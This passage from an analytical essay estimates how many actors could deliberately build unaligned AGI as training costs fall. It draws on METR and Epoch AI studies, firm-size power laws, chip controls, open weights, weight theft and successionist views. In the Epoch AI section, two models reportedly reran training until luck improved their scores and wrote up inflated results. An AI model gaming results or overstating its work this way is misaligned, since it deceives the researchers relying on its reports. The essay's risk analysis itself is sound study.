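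### AI that speeds up AI research

All these rates come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI systems do more of it, methods could improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had 11 weeks to review internal data from Anthropic, including the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

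*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the tests, and it drops to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance.

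Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump in capability with no lasting change of pace, but thinks the internal data on unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR measured how fast models improve, not how fast training gets cheaper. But if algorithmic progress ran at twice its old speed, two years of gains would arrive in one, and a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold. The $1 billion capability would then cost about $4,600 after five years instead of $1.1 million. The acceleration could also grow, as better models speed up the work on their successors. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if it compounds,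 a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not speed up as much.

A test by the research group Epoch AI gives a more modest picture of what AI can do alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of training. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. The standard to match was a method recently published by human researchers, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its own mistakes.

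Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but it also made training much slower. The figure was 15 percent after adjusting for the slowdown and excluding gains from lucky reruns, and even that improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't help at all. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method during their own training, came closer but still did not match it. Owen and Bye take this to mean that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. They also stress that progress has been very fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

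The two findings are compatible because METR looked at a company where expert researchers use AI for whatever it does well, while Epoch AI left models to do a whole project alone. AI can double the pace of a good team by writing code and running experiments, even if it rarely has an important new idea. Its lack of new ideas matters more if Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains came from a couple of big changes, because faster work on small improvements would then lower the price less than another change as big as the transformer. But a company that can run many more experiments may also find such a change sooner.

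A doubled pace of progress at Anthropic would help poorly funded actors less than it helps Anthropic, because the acceleration depends on the company's staff, its chips and models that nobody outside can use. A small group with public models has none of these. Improvements made inside a company lower the price for others only after someone publishes, leaks or rediscovers them. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. If leading companies keep their methods secret for longer, the price of a fixed capability could fall very fast for them and much more slowly for everyone else.

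### The unknown starting price

Nobody can yet apply these rates to AGI, because the price rule requires a starting price and nobody knows what the first AGI will cost to train. The $1 billion in the example is a round number. Each tenfold increase in the starting price adds 2.4 years to the time it takes to fall to a given budget if algorithms improve by a factor of 2 each year, 1.7 years if the factor is 3, and 1.1 years if it is 6. At the middle rate, the price of training an AGI would take about eight and a half years to fall to $1 million if it started at $100 billion, compared with five years if it started at $1 billion. Both periods begin when the first AGI is trained, and that date is also unknown.

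Besides the final training run, a developer pays for staff, data and failed experiments, and then for running the system. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can shift costs from training to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to such models was equivalent to using up to ten times more compute in the main phase of training, but these models are considerably more expensive to run. If AGI works this way, some actors may be able to afford to train it but not to run it on a scale that would make it dangerous.

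The measured rates show how fast existing kinds of performance get cheaper, but AGI may need a method that nobody has found. If so, no actor can build AGI on any budget until someone finds that method. The price could then start at any level, including one that many actors can already afford.

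## From a falling price to a count of capable actors

A lower price adds capable actors only if some budgets lie between the old price and the new one. Very large budgets are rarer than smaller ones, and economists often describe this with a power law, in which the number of actors able to pay a price C is proportional to C^(−α). The exponent α measures how quickly that number falls as the price rises. If α is 1, ten times as many actors can pay $10 million as can pay $100 million, and if α is 2, a hundred times as many can.

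If the price falls by a factor of f, the number of actors who can pay it grows by a factor of f^α. If hardware improves 1.3-fold and algorithms threefold each year, a $1 billion price falls about 900-fold in five years, to $1.1 million. The number of actors who can pay then grows 900-fold if α is 1, but only 30-fold if α is 0.5. Ten actors would become 9,000 with the higher exponent and 300 with the lower one.

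No actor can spend everything it has on one project. But if every actor could spend the same share, say 5 percent of its revenue, the count would be lower by the same factor at every price and would still grow at the same rate.

### Firms and fortunes

Axtell (2001), in *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, used census data on all US firms and found an α of 1.01 for the number of employees and 1.04 for revenue. A power law with an α of about 1 is called Zipf's law. In the raw counts for 1997, 842 firms had at least 9,842 employees and 7,408 had at least 1,094, so a ninefold lower threshold gives 8.8 times as many firms. Over a range closer to the 900-fold example, 54 firms had at least 88,574 employees and 75,824 had at least 122. Lowering the threshold 726-fold therefore raises the count 1,404-fold, which implies an α of about 1.1.

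Kondo, Lewis and Stella dispute this in *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (2018). Their best-fitting power law has an α of only about 0.6, and they find that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of firm size follows a bell curve, fits better even far in the upper tail. They also criticize Axtell's method of fitting a straight line to a graph with logarithmic axes, because a lognormal can look almost straight on such a graph. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) also finds that a lognormal fits well, sometimes better than Zipf's law.

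The figure of 0.6 is probably too low for counting AGI builders. It comes from fitting one curve to all firms with at least one employee, so it mostly reflects the millions of firms too small to train AGI. The lognormal result matters more because, if it is right, there is no single α. The effective exponent is high among the largest firms and lower among smaller ones, so N would multiply quickly while the price was high and more slowly as it fell.

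The number of private fortunes falls faster with size than the number of firms does. Brzezinski (2013), in *Do wealth distributions follow power laws?*, analyzed magazine lists of the richest people. The average α was about 1.5 for the world and 1.4 for the United States. These values are the published exponents minus 1, because the published exponents describe the density of fortunes at each size, while α describes the number above it. Jagielski, Czyżewski and colleagues (2016), in *Income and wealth distribution of the richest Norwegian individuals*, also found about 1.5, using tax data. But a power law was consistent with only 35 percent of Brzezinski's 57 data sets, and a lognormal fitted those about equally well. The fits for the world list also cover only about 300 people in a typical year, so extending them from billionaires to millionaires would be rash.

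| Budgets | α | Growth in the number able to pay after a 900-fold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, Kondo and colleagues | 0.6 | 59 times |
| US firms, Axtell | 1.0 | 900 times |
| Richest Americans, Brzezinski | 1.4 | 14,000 times |
| World's richest people, Brzezinski | 1.5 | 27,000 times |

An α of around 1 is the most sensible default, because most AI developers are companies. States hardly change the growth rate, since there are only about 200 of them and most could already find $1 billion. Outside investors let a start-up with a good pitch spend far more than it earns, but they also watch what it does with the money.

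The count can't keep growing like this forever, because the number of organizations is finite and the power law at best describes the larger ones. Of the roughly 5.5 million US firms in Axtell's data, only 16,079 had 500 employees or more.

Chip supply is a tighter limit, but mainly at the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that if the largest training run of the year uses half of all the compute that goes into training released models, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it uses 5 percent, at most 20 can. In most years since 2017 the share has been between about 10 and 50 percent, which leaves room for two to ten developers.

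Chip supply matters less for a capability that has become cheap. With an α of 1, the number of actors grows exactly as fast as the price falls, so total spending stays the same. Ten actors paying $1 billion each would spend about $10 billion in total, as would 9,000 actors paying $1.1 million each. Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. With an α of 1.5, total spending would rise 30-fold, to $300 billion, and buyers would run into shortages or push the price back up.

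### What money does not buy

Many actors who can pay for a training run still could not carry one out, at least not soon. Most of the other barriers effectively raise the price. For example, a newcomer that wastes four-fifths of its compute through inexperience pays five times the normal price. With an α of 1, a fivefold increase for everyone cuts the count to a fifth. Because the price keeps falling, the increase also delays each actor by a little over a year at the rates above.

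Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, and governments decide who may buy the best ones. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, which let them use the chips without importing them. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...*). According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely lost access to chips in overseas data centers.

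A company that takes twice as long over each model still becomes a capable actor, but later. Some chips also get past the controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At tens of thousands of dollars each, that would be on the order of 100,000 chips, which is plenty for an actor that only wants to repeat what the leaders did some years earlier.

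Electricity supply limits the largest data centers most. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lowered its median and aggressive projections of AI investment to 2030 because the original versions implied an unreasonably high demand for power. A $1 million training run fits in an existing data center, so it needs no new power station.

**Staff.** The best evidence on skill comes from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022 on how other developers caught up with GPT-3. It estimates that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million for compute would have required the talent and hardware of the top three to seven labs. With about $10 million, a team of about four people with two years of full-time experience between them in training fairly large models could have done it, because the larger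 budget would have covered more failed attempts and less efficient runs. In this example, an ordinary team needs about five times the compute budget of a top one.

Salaries also limit how far the price can fall. The same case studies put the labor for a GPT-3-like project at about $1.7 million, which is a small part of a $1 billion project but more than the cost of compute once that falls to $1.1 million. When labor is included in both the starting and final costs, the total falls about 360-fold instead of 900-fold, and with an α of 1 the number of actors grows 360-fold. AI that does more of the engineering would reduce the labor cost.

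Data was a minor obstacle to building GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimates that the unprocessed training text cost around $660,000 to produce, and that compute cost about 31 times as much. AGI might need data that nobody can collect from the web, such as long records of skilled work, which could be much harder for a newcomer to get.

If secret methods made training ten times cheaper for insiders, outsiders would pay ten times as much as insiders. Most of the insights behind GPT-3 soon became public. Rethink Priorities guesses that if the key papers had stayed secret, another developer would have taken about six months (range: one to 18) to discover either the same capabilities or the scaling laws behind them. That guess is for the quickest rival, and a small group might take much longer.

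Surcharges multiply when they fall on the same actor. Suppose 9,000 actors could afford the project at its base price, but inexperience multiplies the cost by five and secrecy by ten. The project then costs each of them 50 times as much, and only 180 can afford it if α is 1. The number would return to 9,000 after about three more years if the price kept falling at the same rate. Hard limits such as export bans are harder to combine because they overlap. If half the candidates can get chips and half can get staff, the share that can get both is a quarter when the two are unrelated, but nearly half when the same well-connected companies tend to get both.

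### Shortcuts past the training cost

An actor doesn't have to train a system from scratch. It can start from open weights, which are a trained model's parameters published for anyone to download, run and modify. It can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation, or steal the stronger model's weights.

Open weights can greatly raise the count. By 2022, about ten developers had trained models comparable to GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run such a model on their own once the weights of a few were available. If the weights of an aligned AGI were released, someone who wanted an unaligned system might only have to alter it, and N would include everyone able to do that. Falling prices would take over three years to raise the count from ten actors to 1,000 at the rates above with an α of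 1, while a single release could do it in a day and could not be reversed.

So far, open models have usually trailed the frontier. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that 38 of 81 large models had downloadable weights, but the largest of these used only about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4. Whether open models keep trailing depends on a handful of developers. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because a single developer willing to release the weights of a frontier model would be enough to close the gap, even if all the others declined.

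Distillation also depends on the leaders, who can restrict access to the stronger model or watch for suspicious use. A thief needs to succeed only once, against one developer, and can then publish the weights for others to download. Rethink Priorities left leaks and espionage out of its case studies because they did not seem to have mattered by 2022. But AGI would be worth far more effort to steal than GPT-3 was, so this is only weak evidence that they won't matter for AGI.

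An actor who gets AGI by any of these routes must still pay to run it. For a GPT-3-like model, Rethink Priorities estimates that the largest practical deployment would cost about 20 percent as much in compute as developing the model, with a range of 10 to 68 percent. An actor who gets AGI for free might still be unable to run many copies of it. The running cost hardly matters for small models, since generating 150 million words with one openly available model cost about $240.

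### How quickly others matched GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3 is the best-documented case. Rethink Priorities estimates that the compute for its final training run cost $12 million, well above the $4.6 million minimum that others quote, and that the total including experiments was $49 million. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model seven months later. The first team to replicate GPT-3 on purpose and say so was at Meta, 23 months after publication. Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what OpenAI's cost, and its core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25. The volunteer group EleutherAI also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by late 2022.

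By the time Meta finished, there were about 11 models in this class. Counting one developer per model, which is generous, N rose from 1 to 11 while the price fell sevenfold, so α was about 1.2. But DeepMind and Google already had the money, chips and staff in 2020. According to the case studies, they lacked the insight that such models were so useful. Counting these two as capable from the start, N rose from 3 to 11 and α was about 0.7. Both values are near the default of 1, but this could be a coincidence, because publicity about GPT-3 also drew developers in.

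The method does much worse at predicting the level of N from money alone. The 7,408 US firms with more than about 1,000 employees could probably each have paid the $6 million that Meta's project spent on compute in total. Only about ten developers worldwide trained such a model, a gap of more than 600 to one. Some of the gap is due to missing skills, but most of these firms are in unrelated industries, such as groceries or insurance, and had no reason to try. Rethink Priorities is 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of those two years came from a company with more than $10 million in capital and a focus on machine learning, or from a partnership that included one. When using the power law, it is therefore better to start from an observed number of developers and use α only to project its growth.

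Later counts use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Rahman and colleagues found two models from 2020 trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale of GPT-3, and 81 in total by the end of March 2024. Companies built 71 of these on their own, academic groups two, government institutions two, and partnerships between companies and academics six. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed this threshold. A run of 10^23 FLOP cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars by then, so the total still looks small compared with the number of organizations that could afford one.

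Rahman and colleagues counted a handful of models above 10^22 FLOP in 2020 and hundreds in 2024. GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, was below that threshold. Data on models that small are much worse, because databases tend to leave them out unless they break a record.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model to use more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above that level and 22 more that might be. The pace was similar after GPT-3, with 29 models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2022 in Kumar and Manning's data. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used more compute than GPT-4, and Anthropic's chief executive said it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

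### Models are not actors

The 33 models came from only 12 developers. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five. If each developer had a 1 percent chance of deliberately building unaligned AGI, the formula gives an 11 percent chance that at least one of the 12 would do so. Counting each model as a separate actor would raise that to 28 percent.

Model counts can also be too low. They leave out any company or state that could train such a model but hasn't, perhaps because it is cheaper to rent one, and any that trained one in secret. Rahman and colleagues say it would be useful to find out how many organizations can build large models, but that this was beyond the scope of their work.

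The same caution applies to forecasts. Kumar and Manning projected how much compute the world will use for AI, assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models by the end of each year, with 90 percent intervals.

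| Training compute | 2024 | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 23 (18–27) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 0 | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI, using a different method, expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios range from 10 to 80 models for 2027 and from 61 to 528 for 2030. Kumar and Manning's intervals contain every historical count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a fairly easy test because they fitted their model to data from the same years.

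If there were still 2.75 models per developer, as in the mid-2025 list, 165 models would mean about 60 developers. The real number could be well below that, since established companies keep adding new models to the total. But a fixed capability takes less compute every year, so the number of developers able to reach it grows faster than the number above a fixed compute threshold.

Kumar and Manning expect only 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, with no upward trend through 2028. The number of capable actors grows at levels the leading developers have already passed. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that even if leading developers correctly judged a model to be uncontrollable and refused to deploy it, falling costs would still give others the ability to build one.

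### What counts as one actor

The formula multiplies across separate decisions, so an actor should be anyone who can start building AGI without someone else's permission. A list of companies rarely matches this definition.

A subsidiary counts as part of its parent if the parent would notice a dangerous project and could stop it. Rahman and colleagues list Google and DeepMind separately for the years before their AI teams merged in 2023, although Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. That makes sense for a history of research, but the formula should count them as two actors only if DeepMind could have pursued a dangerous project without Google finding out or objecting.

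A government and the ten AI companies it controls count as one actor if none of the companies can begin a large project without its approval. If the companies are free to act and the government can also order its own project, there are 11 actors. A government that lets companies choose but inspects their work raises d, the chance that somebody stops an attempt, without reducing N.

Similarly, a partnership in which every partner has a veto counts as one actor, and probably an unusually cautious one. Once each partner has its own copy of the weights, each counts as a separate actor.

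Factions inside a laboratory are the hardest to count. If a few engineers could redirect a training run or leave with the weights without their managers noticing, they are a separate actor, even though their employer paid for everything. If each of the 12 developers contained two such groups, N would be 36 instead of 12, even with no change in the price of training. A laboratory can lower this part of N by requiring several people to approve every large run and every copy of the weights.

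## How likely one capable actor is to do it on purpose

Even with a perfect count of capable actors, nobody could calculate the risk without p, the chance that one of them deliberately builds unaligned AGI. There is no direct way to measure p, since as far as anyone knows no actor has yet been able to build AGI of any kind. But a deliberate build needs four things, and there is some evidence about each. Somebody has to want an AGI that will not serve or answer to humans, or at least be content with one. They have to decide to build it and not just talk about it. They have to command enough money, chips and staff. And they have to keep going until the system is finished. This gives

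p = P(wants it) × P(acts) × P(commands the resources) × P(keeps going)

Each probability after the first applies only to people who meet the earlier conditions. A capable actor has the resources by definition, but most capable actors are organizations, and the person who wants unaligned AGI may be a junior researcher who can't start a large training run without approval. Any big organization probably employs somebody with extreme views. If one person in a thousand wanted unaligned AGI, a company with 2,000 employees would have an 86 percent chance of employing at least one of them. The risk depends on whether such a person is in charge or could get around the people who are.

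Suppose 5 percent of capable actors have somebody influential who wants unaligned AGI, a fifth of those people would act, 30 percent of those who act would gain control of the resources, and half of those would finish. Then p, the chance that one capable actor builds it on purpose, is 0.15 percent. For the 12 developers that had trained models with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, the chance of at least one deliberate build would be 1.8 percent. The four inputs are made up, and errors in them multiply. If all four were twice as high, p would be 2.4 percent and the chance of at least one build would be 25 percent. If all four were half as high, the chance of at least one build would be about 0.1 percent.

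Multiplying figures for people in general can also easily make p too small. Perhaps one executive in a hundred wants AI to replace humanity, and one in a hundred would risk prison for a cause. Multiplying these gives one in 10,000. But an executive who thinks the future of the universe depends on a successor to humanity is much more likely than average to take that risk. If half of the executives with that belief would take it, the combined figure is one in 200.

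### Four views that people confuse

A person can be relaxed about AI taking charge for several reasons, and only some of them would lead to a deliberate unaligned build.

| View | Would someone who holds it build unaligned AGI on purpose? |
|---|---|
| AI should replace humanity | Perhaps, but many would want the right kind of successor |
| Humans should give an aligned AI control | No, because the plan depends on alignment |
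| Aligning AI with human wishes is wrong | Yes, if they build AGI at all |
| Humanity should end | Perhaps, but an obedient AGI or a pathogen might suit them better |

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes AI successionists as people who consider AI humanity's rightful heir, think it wrong to align AI with human values, and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. That definition combines most of the views in the table, and plenty of people hold only one of them. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher who campaigns for a "worthy successor," wants AI to carry consciousness further than humans can and to create forms of moral value that humans can't imagine. An AGI that filled the galaxy with something worthless would fail by that standard. Building a worthy successor on purpose is therefore a hard technical problem, rather like alignment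 with a different target. A successionist who takes that problem seriously has a reason to wait, unlike someone who regards any more intelligent system as an improvement.

The essayist Scott Alexander distinguishes succession from "handoverism," the view that humans should keep putting their own interests first but may serve them best by letting aligned AIs take control. He finds handover plausible and says almost everyone in AI safety opposes succession, according to *AI*, the first part of a newsletter series on the subject (Parekh, 2026). In the most radical version of handover, once people were convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. The AI would no longer answer to humans, but its builders would expect it to serve them. If the builders were wrong, the result could be as bad as that of a deliberate build, and nobody could correct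 it. But that result would be an accident, so it belongs in a separate calculation from deliberate builds.

Some people want to merge with machines or upload their minds, and want humanity to give way to these transformed versions of itself. Émile P. Torres, who wrote about the Doomsday App as Phil Torres, complains in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word "successionism" hides this group, and distinguishes them from people who want independent AI systems to displace humans. Torres considers both groups a threat to the human species, and argues that even those who hope ordinary humans will live alongside their successors are mistaken, because the successors would have no reason to keep humans around. Torres may be right about where the plan would lead, but anyone who hopes an AGI will upload them needs one that cares what they want, and so has a strong motive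 to get alignment right.

People who want humanity to end could build an AGI with hostile goals of its own, or they could build an obedient one and order it to kill everyone. Many would find the obedient one more dependable. Using it this way would be misuse of a system that follows its operator's intentions, which is a different kind of disaster from the one p refers to.

### Who wants AI to replace humanity

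The best-known sympathizer is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, by Landymore, summarizes a Wall Street Journal essay in which David A. Price calls Sutton and others "cheerful apocalyptics." Sutton compared AI systems to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. He also said that humans weren't sacred, and that replacing them would be OK if they were really holding the universe back. This is close to the view that alignment itself is wrong. But his remark about replacement depends on a large assumption, and Landymore points out that Sutton doesn't run a big technology company or design its models.

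Larry Page had far more resources. The physicist Max Tegmark later recalled that at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015, the Google co-founder argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page also accused Musk of "speciesism" for siding with humans. Both stories come from people other than Page and describe an argument at a party. If they are accurate, a successionist was running one of the world's richest technology companies. No deliberate build followed, but this proves very little about what Page would have chosen, because nobody at Google could have built AGI at the time.

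Faggella's supporters met at an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Vox reported that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with people from think tanks that help shape US AI policy. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said it would be okay if humans did not survive, since AI systems learn from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Others at the event wanted to merge with machines, and not everyone accepted the label "successionist." Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Attendance therefore doesn't show how many people want AI to replace humans, and the researcher's remark expressed acceptance of human extinction, which is weaker than a plan to cause it.

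Vox called successionism "not a fringe view." Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who knows the industry well, told the Wall Street Journal that believers were few but held positions of great influence. These judgements are compatible, because Vox was also writing mainly about influence. The relevant group for p is the very small number of people who control a capable actor. A belief that is rare among researchers could be common in that group or absent from it. With only a dozen or so leading developers, a single conversion would change the share of believers by several percentage points.

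Musk's views are hard to classify, even though he discusses them in public. Teslo (2026) notes in *Handing over humanity* that Musk first took an interest in AI to oppose Page's successionism, but now describes the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader." (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) Parekh classes this as resignation. Musk has also backed technology to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up. He has the money and chips to act on whatever he believes, but it is not clear that he wants an AGI that ignores humans.

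Signs of sympathy can be even less reliable. Vox mentions that the investor Marc Andreessen named thinkers from effective accelerationism among his "patron saints." The founder of that movement has written that it has no particular allegiance to biological life. But Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* declares that humans will always be the masters of technology. He would therefore count as a successionist by his friends and slogans but not by what he wrote.

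*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) gives a reason to expect successionism to spread among AI developers. It argues that many of them know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to think of themselves as good. Successionism relieves this discomfort by presenting the replacement of humanity as noble or inevitable. The discomfort should be greatest for those closest to AGI, in time and in their social circle, so P(wants it) could rise just as more actors become capable. But the post describes successionism as a less common way to relieve the discomfort than believing that it is better for the good guys to build AGI first, or that the risk isn't that high. One reader objected that a similar story would explain the spread of worries about AI safety. The explanation is plausible but untested.

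The commenter on Bergal's 2020 post doubted the 1 percent figure after meeting two people who were set on building AGI. If only 1 percent of such people were willing to build it unaligned, the chance of meeting two willing people in a row would be one in 10,000. But only one of them gave a successionist reason, which was wanting more complexity in the universe. The other was ready to "walk over bodies", which shows ruthlessness but not a preference for an unaligned system. Neither was a capable actor. The anecdote is a good reason not to assume that everyone who wants AGI wants it for ordinary reasons, but it can't be used to estimate p.

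No published survey seems to have asked the people who build AI whether they want it to replace humanity. Polls of the public suggest that the idea would be very unpopular. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, in which 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI and 68 percent wanted humans to make all major decisions. The remaining 41 and 32 percent can't be counted as wanting AI to replace humanity, because they include people who were unsure and because the questions described a future in which AI had gone well.

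Even a survey of AI developers could not easily measure numbers as small as p. It would need thousands of honest answers from people in positions of power to tell a share of 0.1 percent from one of 0.5 percent. A few joking or careless answers would distort the result, and some real believers would hide their view. The people at Faggella's symposium knew their view was taboo, and Vox's reporter could attend only by agreeing to name no one but the keynote speakers.

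### The 30 to 40 percent who support handover

Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, estimated in November 2026 that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community outside the AI companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among the companies' core staff. This is the only number in circulation, and it measures how many people hold a view, not how likely one capable actor is to act on it. Teslo based this personal estimate on conversations in San Francisco, where she had lived for three weeks. The people she describes range from those who would welcome a benevolent AI ruler to those resigned to one because they fear something worse.

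Using this figure as p would be a serious mistake, because supporters of handover want to give power to an aligned AI, and most of them would regard a deliberate unaligned build as a catastrophe. A p of 35 percent would put the chance of at least one deliberate build among 12 developers at 99.4 percent. Teslo distinguishes supporters of handover from people who welcome human extinction, a position she says does not seem popular or common.

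Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people agree that this is inevitable, not that it is good. Believing it is inevitable can lower P(acts), because a successionist who is sure that AI will take over anyway can leave the work and the legal risk to others. It can also raise P(acts), because someone with doubts about taking part may decide that refusing would change nothing.

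The argument over handover became a public dispute about Anthropic in late November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed sources who said that many inside the company think humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The article also listed remarks by Dario Amodei, including that people will want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI. He had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

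Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) quotes him as saying AI should stay subject to legitimate democratic processes. He also said the reporting had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that does a whole task by itself, such as designing a drug.

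Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that the statement matched Amodei's earlier public remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports handover. Who is right makes almost no difference to p, because even if Amodei favors giving control to an aligned AI, that gives him no reason to build an unaligned one.

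Denials are also weak evidence about the people who matter most here, because a leader who secretly planned to build an unaligned AGI would deny it as firmly as anyone else. If leaders with and without such a plan are about equally likely to deny having one, a denial should hardly change anyone's estimate.

### People who would kill everyone

Research on terrorism starts instead with people who clearly want mass death and examines whether they could cause it. *Who Would Destroy the World?* (Torres, 2018) surveys "omnicidal agents," its term for people who would kill everyone if they had the means. They include religious groups that hope to bring about the apocalypse, radical environmentalists who see humans as a disease, people who think ending all life is the only way to end suffering, and lone killers with a grudge against the whole species. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual."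 The survey's cases show that these motives are real and varied, but not how common they are.

In *Existential Terrorism* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman find that several violent groups have shown an interest in destroying humanity, but that their ambitions have always far exceeded their abilities. They describe three ways terrorists might cause an existential catastrophe: attacking humanity directly, sabotaging the measures that protect people from some other danger, or setting off wider damage to the systems society depends on. A direct attack would take extraordinary capability. The other two would take much less, but they would lead to extinction only in unusual circumstances. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the risk is extremely low in the near to medium term, though not zero.

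For AGI, sabotage might mean removing the safeguards from someone else's system, which a group that could never train its own might still manage.

Omnicidal groups and successionists both contribute little to p at present. Omnicidal groups have the motive and often the will to act, but they lack the resources. Successionists in the industry are closer to the resources, but there is no public evidence that any of them has decided to build an unaligned AGI. Falling costs mainly remove the obstacle of lacking resources. If a training run cost $1 million, a cult with rich members could pay for one, but a successionist held back by doubts, family or the law would still have the same reasons not to act.

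An omnicidal group would also have to prefer AGI to other ways of killing everyone. AGI takes a long time to build and requires rare skills, so someone who only wants people dead may find a pathogen simpler. Successionists, who want AI to inherit the universe, have no substitute for AGI. They may therefore account for more of p than their peaceful manner suggests, even if far fewer of them would act.

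### Why people with the means might not use them

Among those who want unaligned AGI and could build it, several things reduce P(acts). The most obvious is that the builder might die. One commenter on Bergal's post argued that if an unaligned AGI does enough harm to society as a whole, the harm to each person, including the builder, is still death. The risk of death deters people who want to go on living, but not those who want everyone dead or would give their lives for a successor.

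The need for money also restrains some actors. In the same discussion, a commenter observed that nobody can sell access to a system without some reason to believe it will help the customer. An actor that depends on investors and customers therefore loses its income if it openly builds an AGI that serves nobody. A billionaire or a state can ignore the market, and so can a small group once training is cheap enough to pay for out of savings. Someone replied to the commenter that people often fail to follow their incentives because they don't understand how much danger they are in. That is a good point about accidents, but it hardly applies to someone who knowingly builds unaligned AGI.

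Keeping going is a separate condition because building a large system takes time, and people change their minds. If a project takes two years and its leader has a 3 percent chance of abandoning it each month, it has a 48 percent chance of lasting to the end. If it takes six months, the chance is 83 percent. Anything that makes training quicker as well as cheaper therefore raises p, even if nobody's motives change. (Outsiders may also stop an attempt, but that belongs to d, the stopping probability.)

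### What a clean record proves

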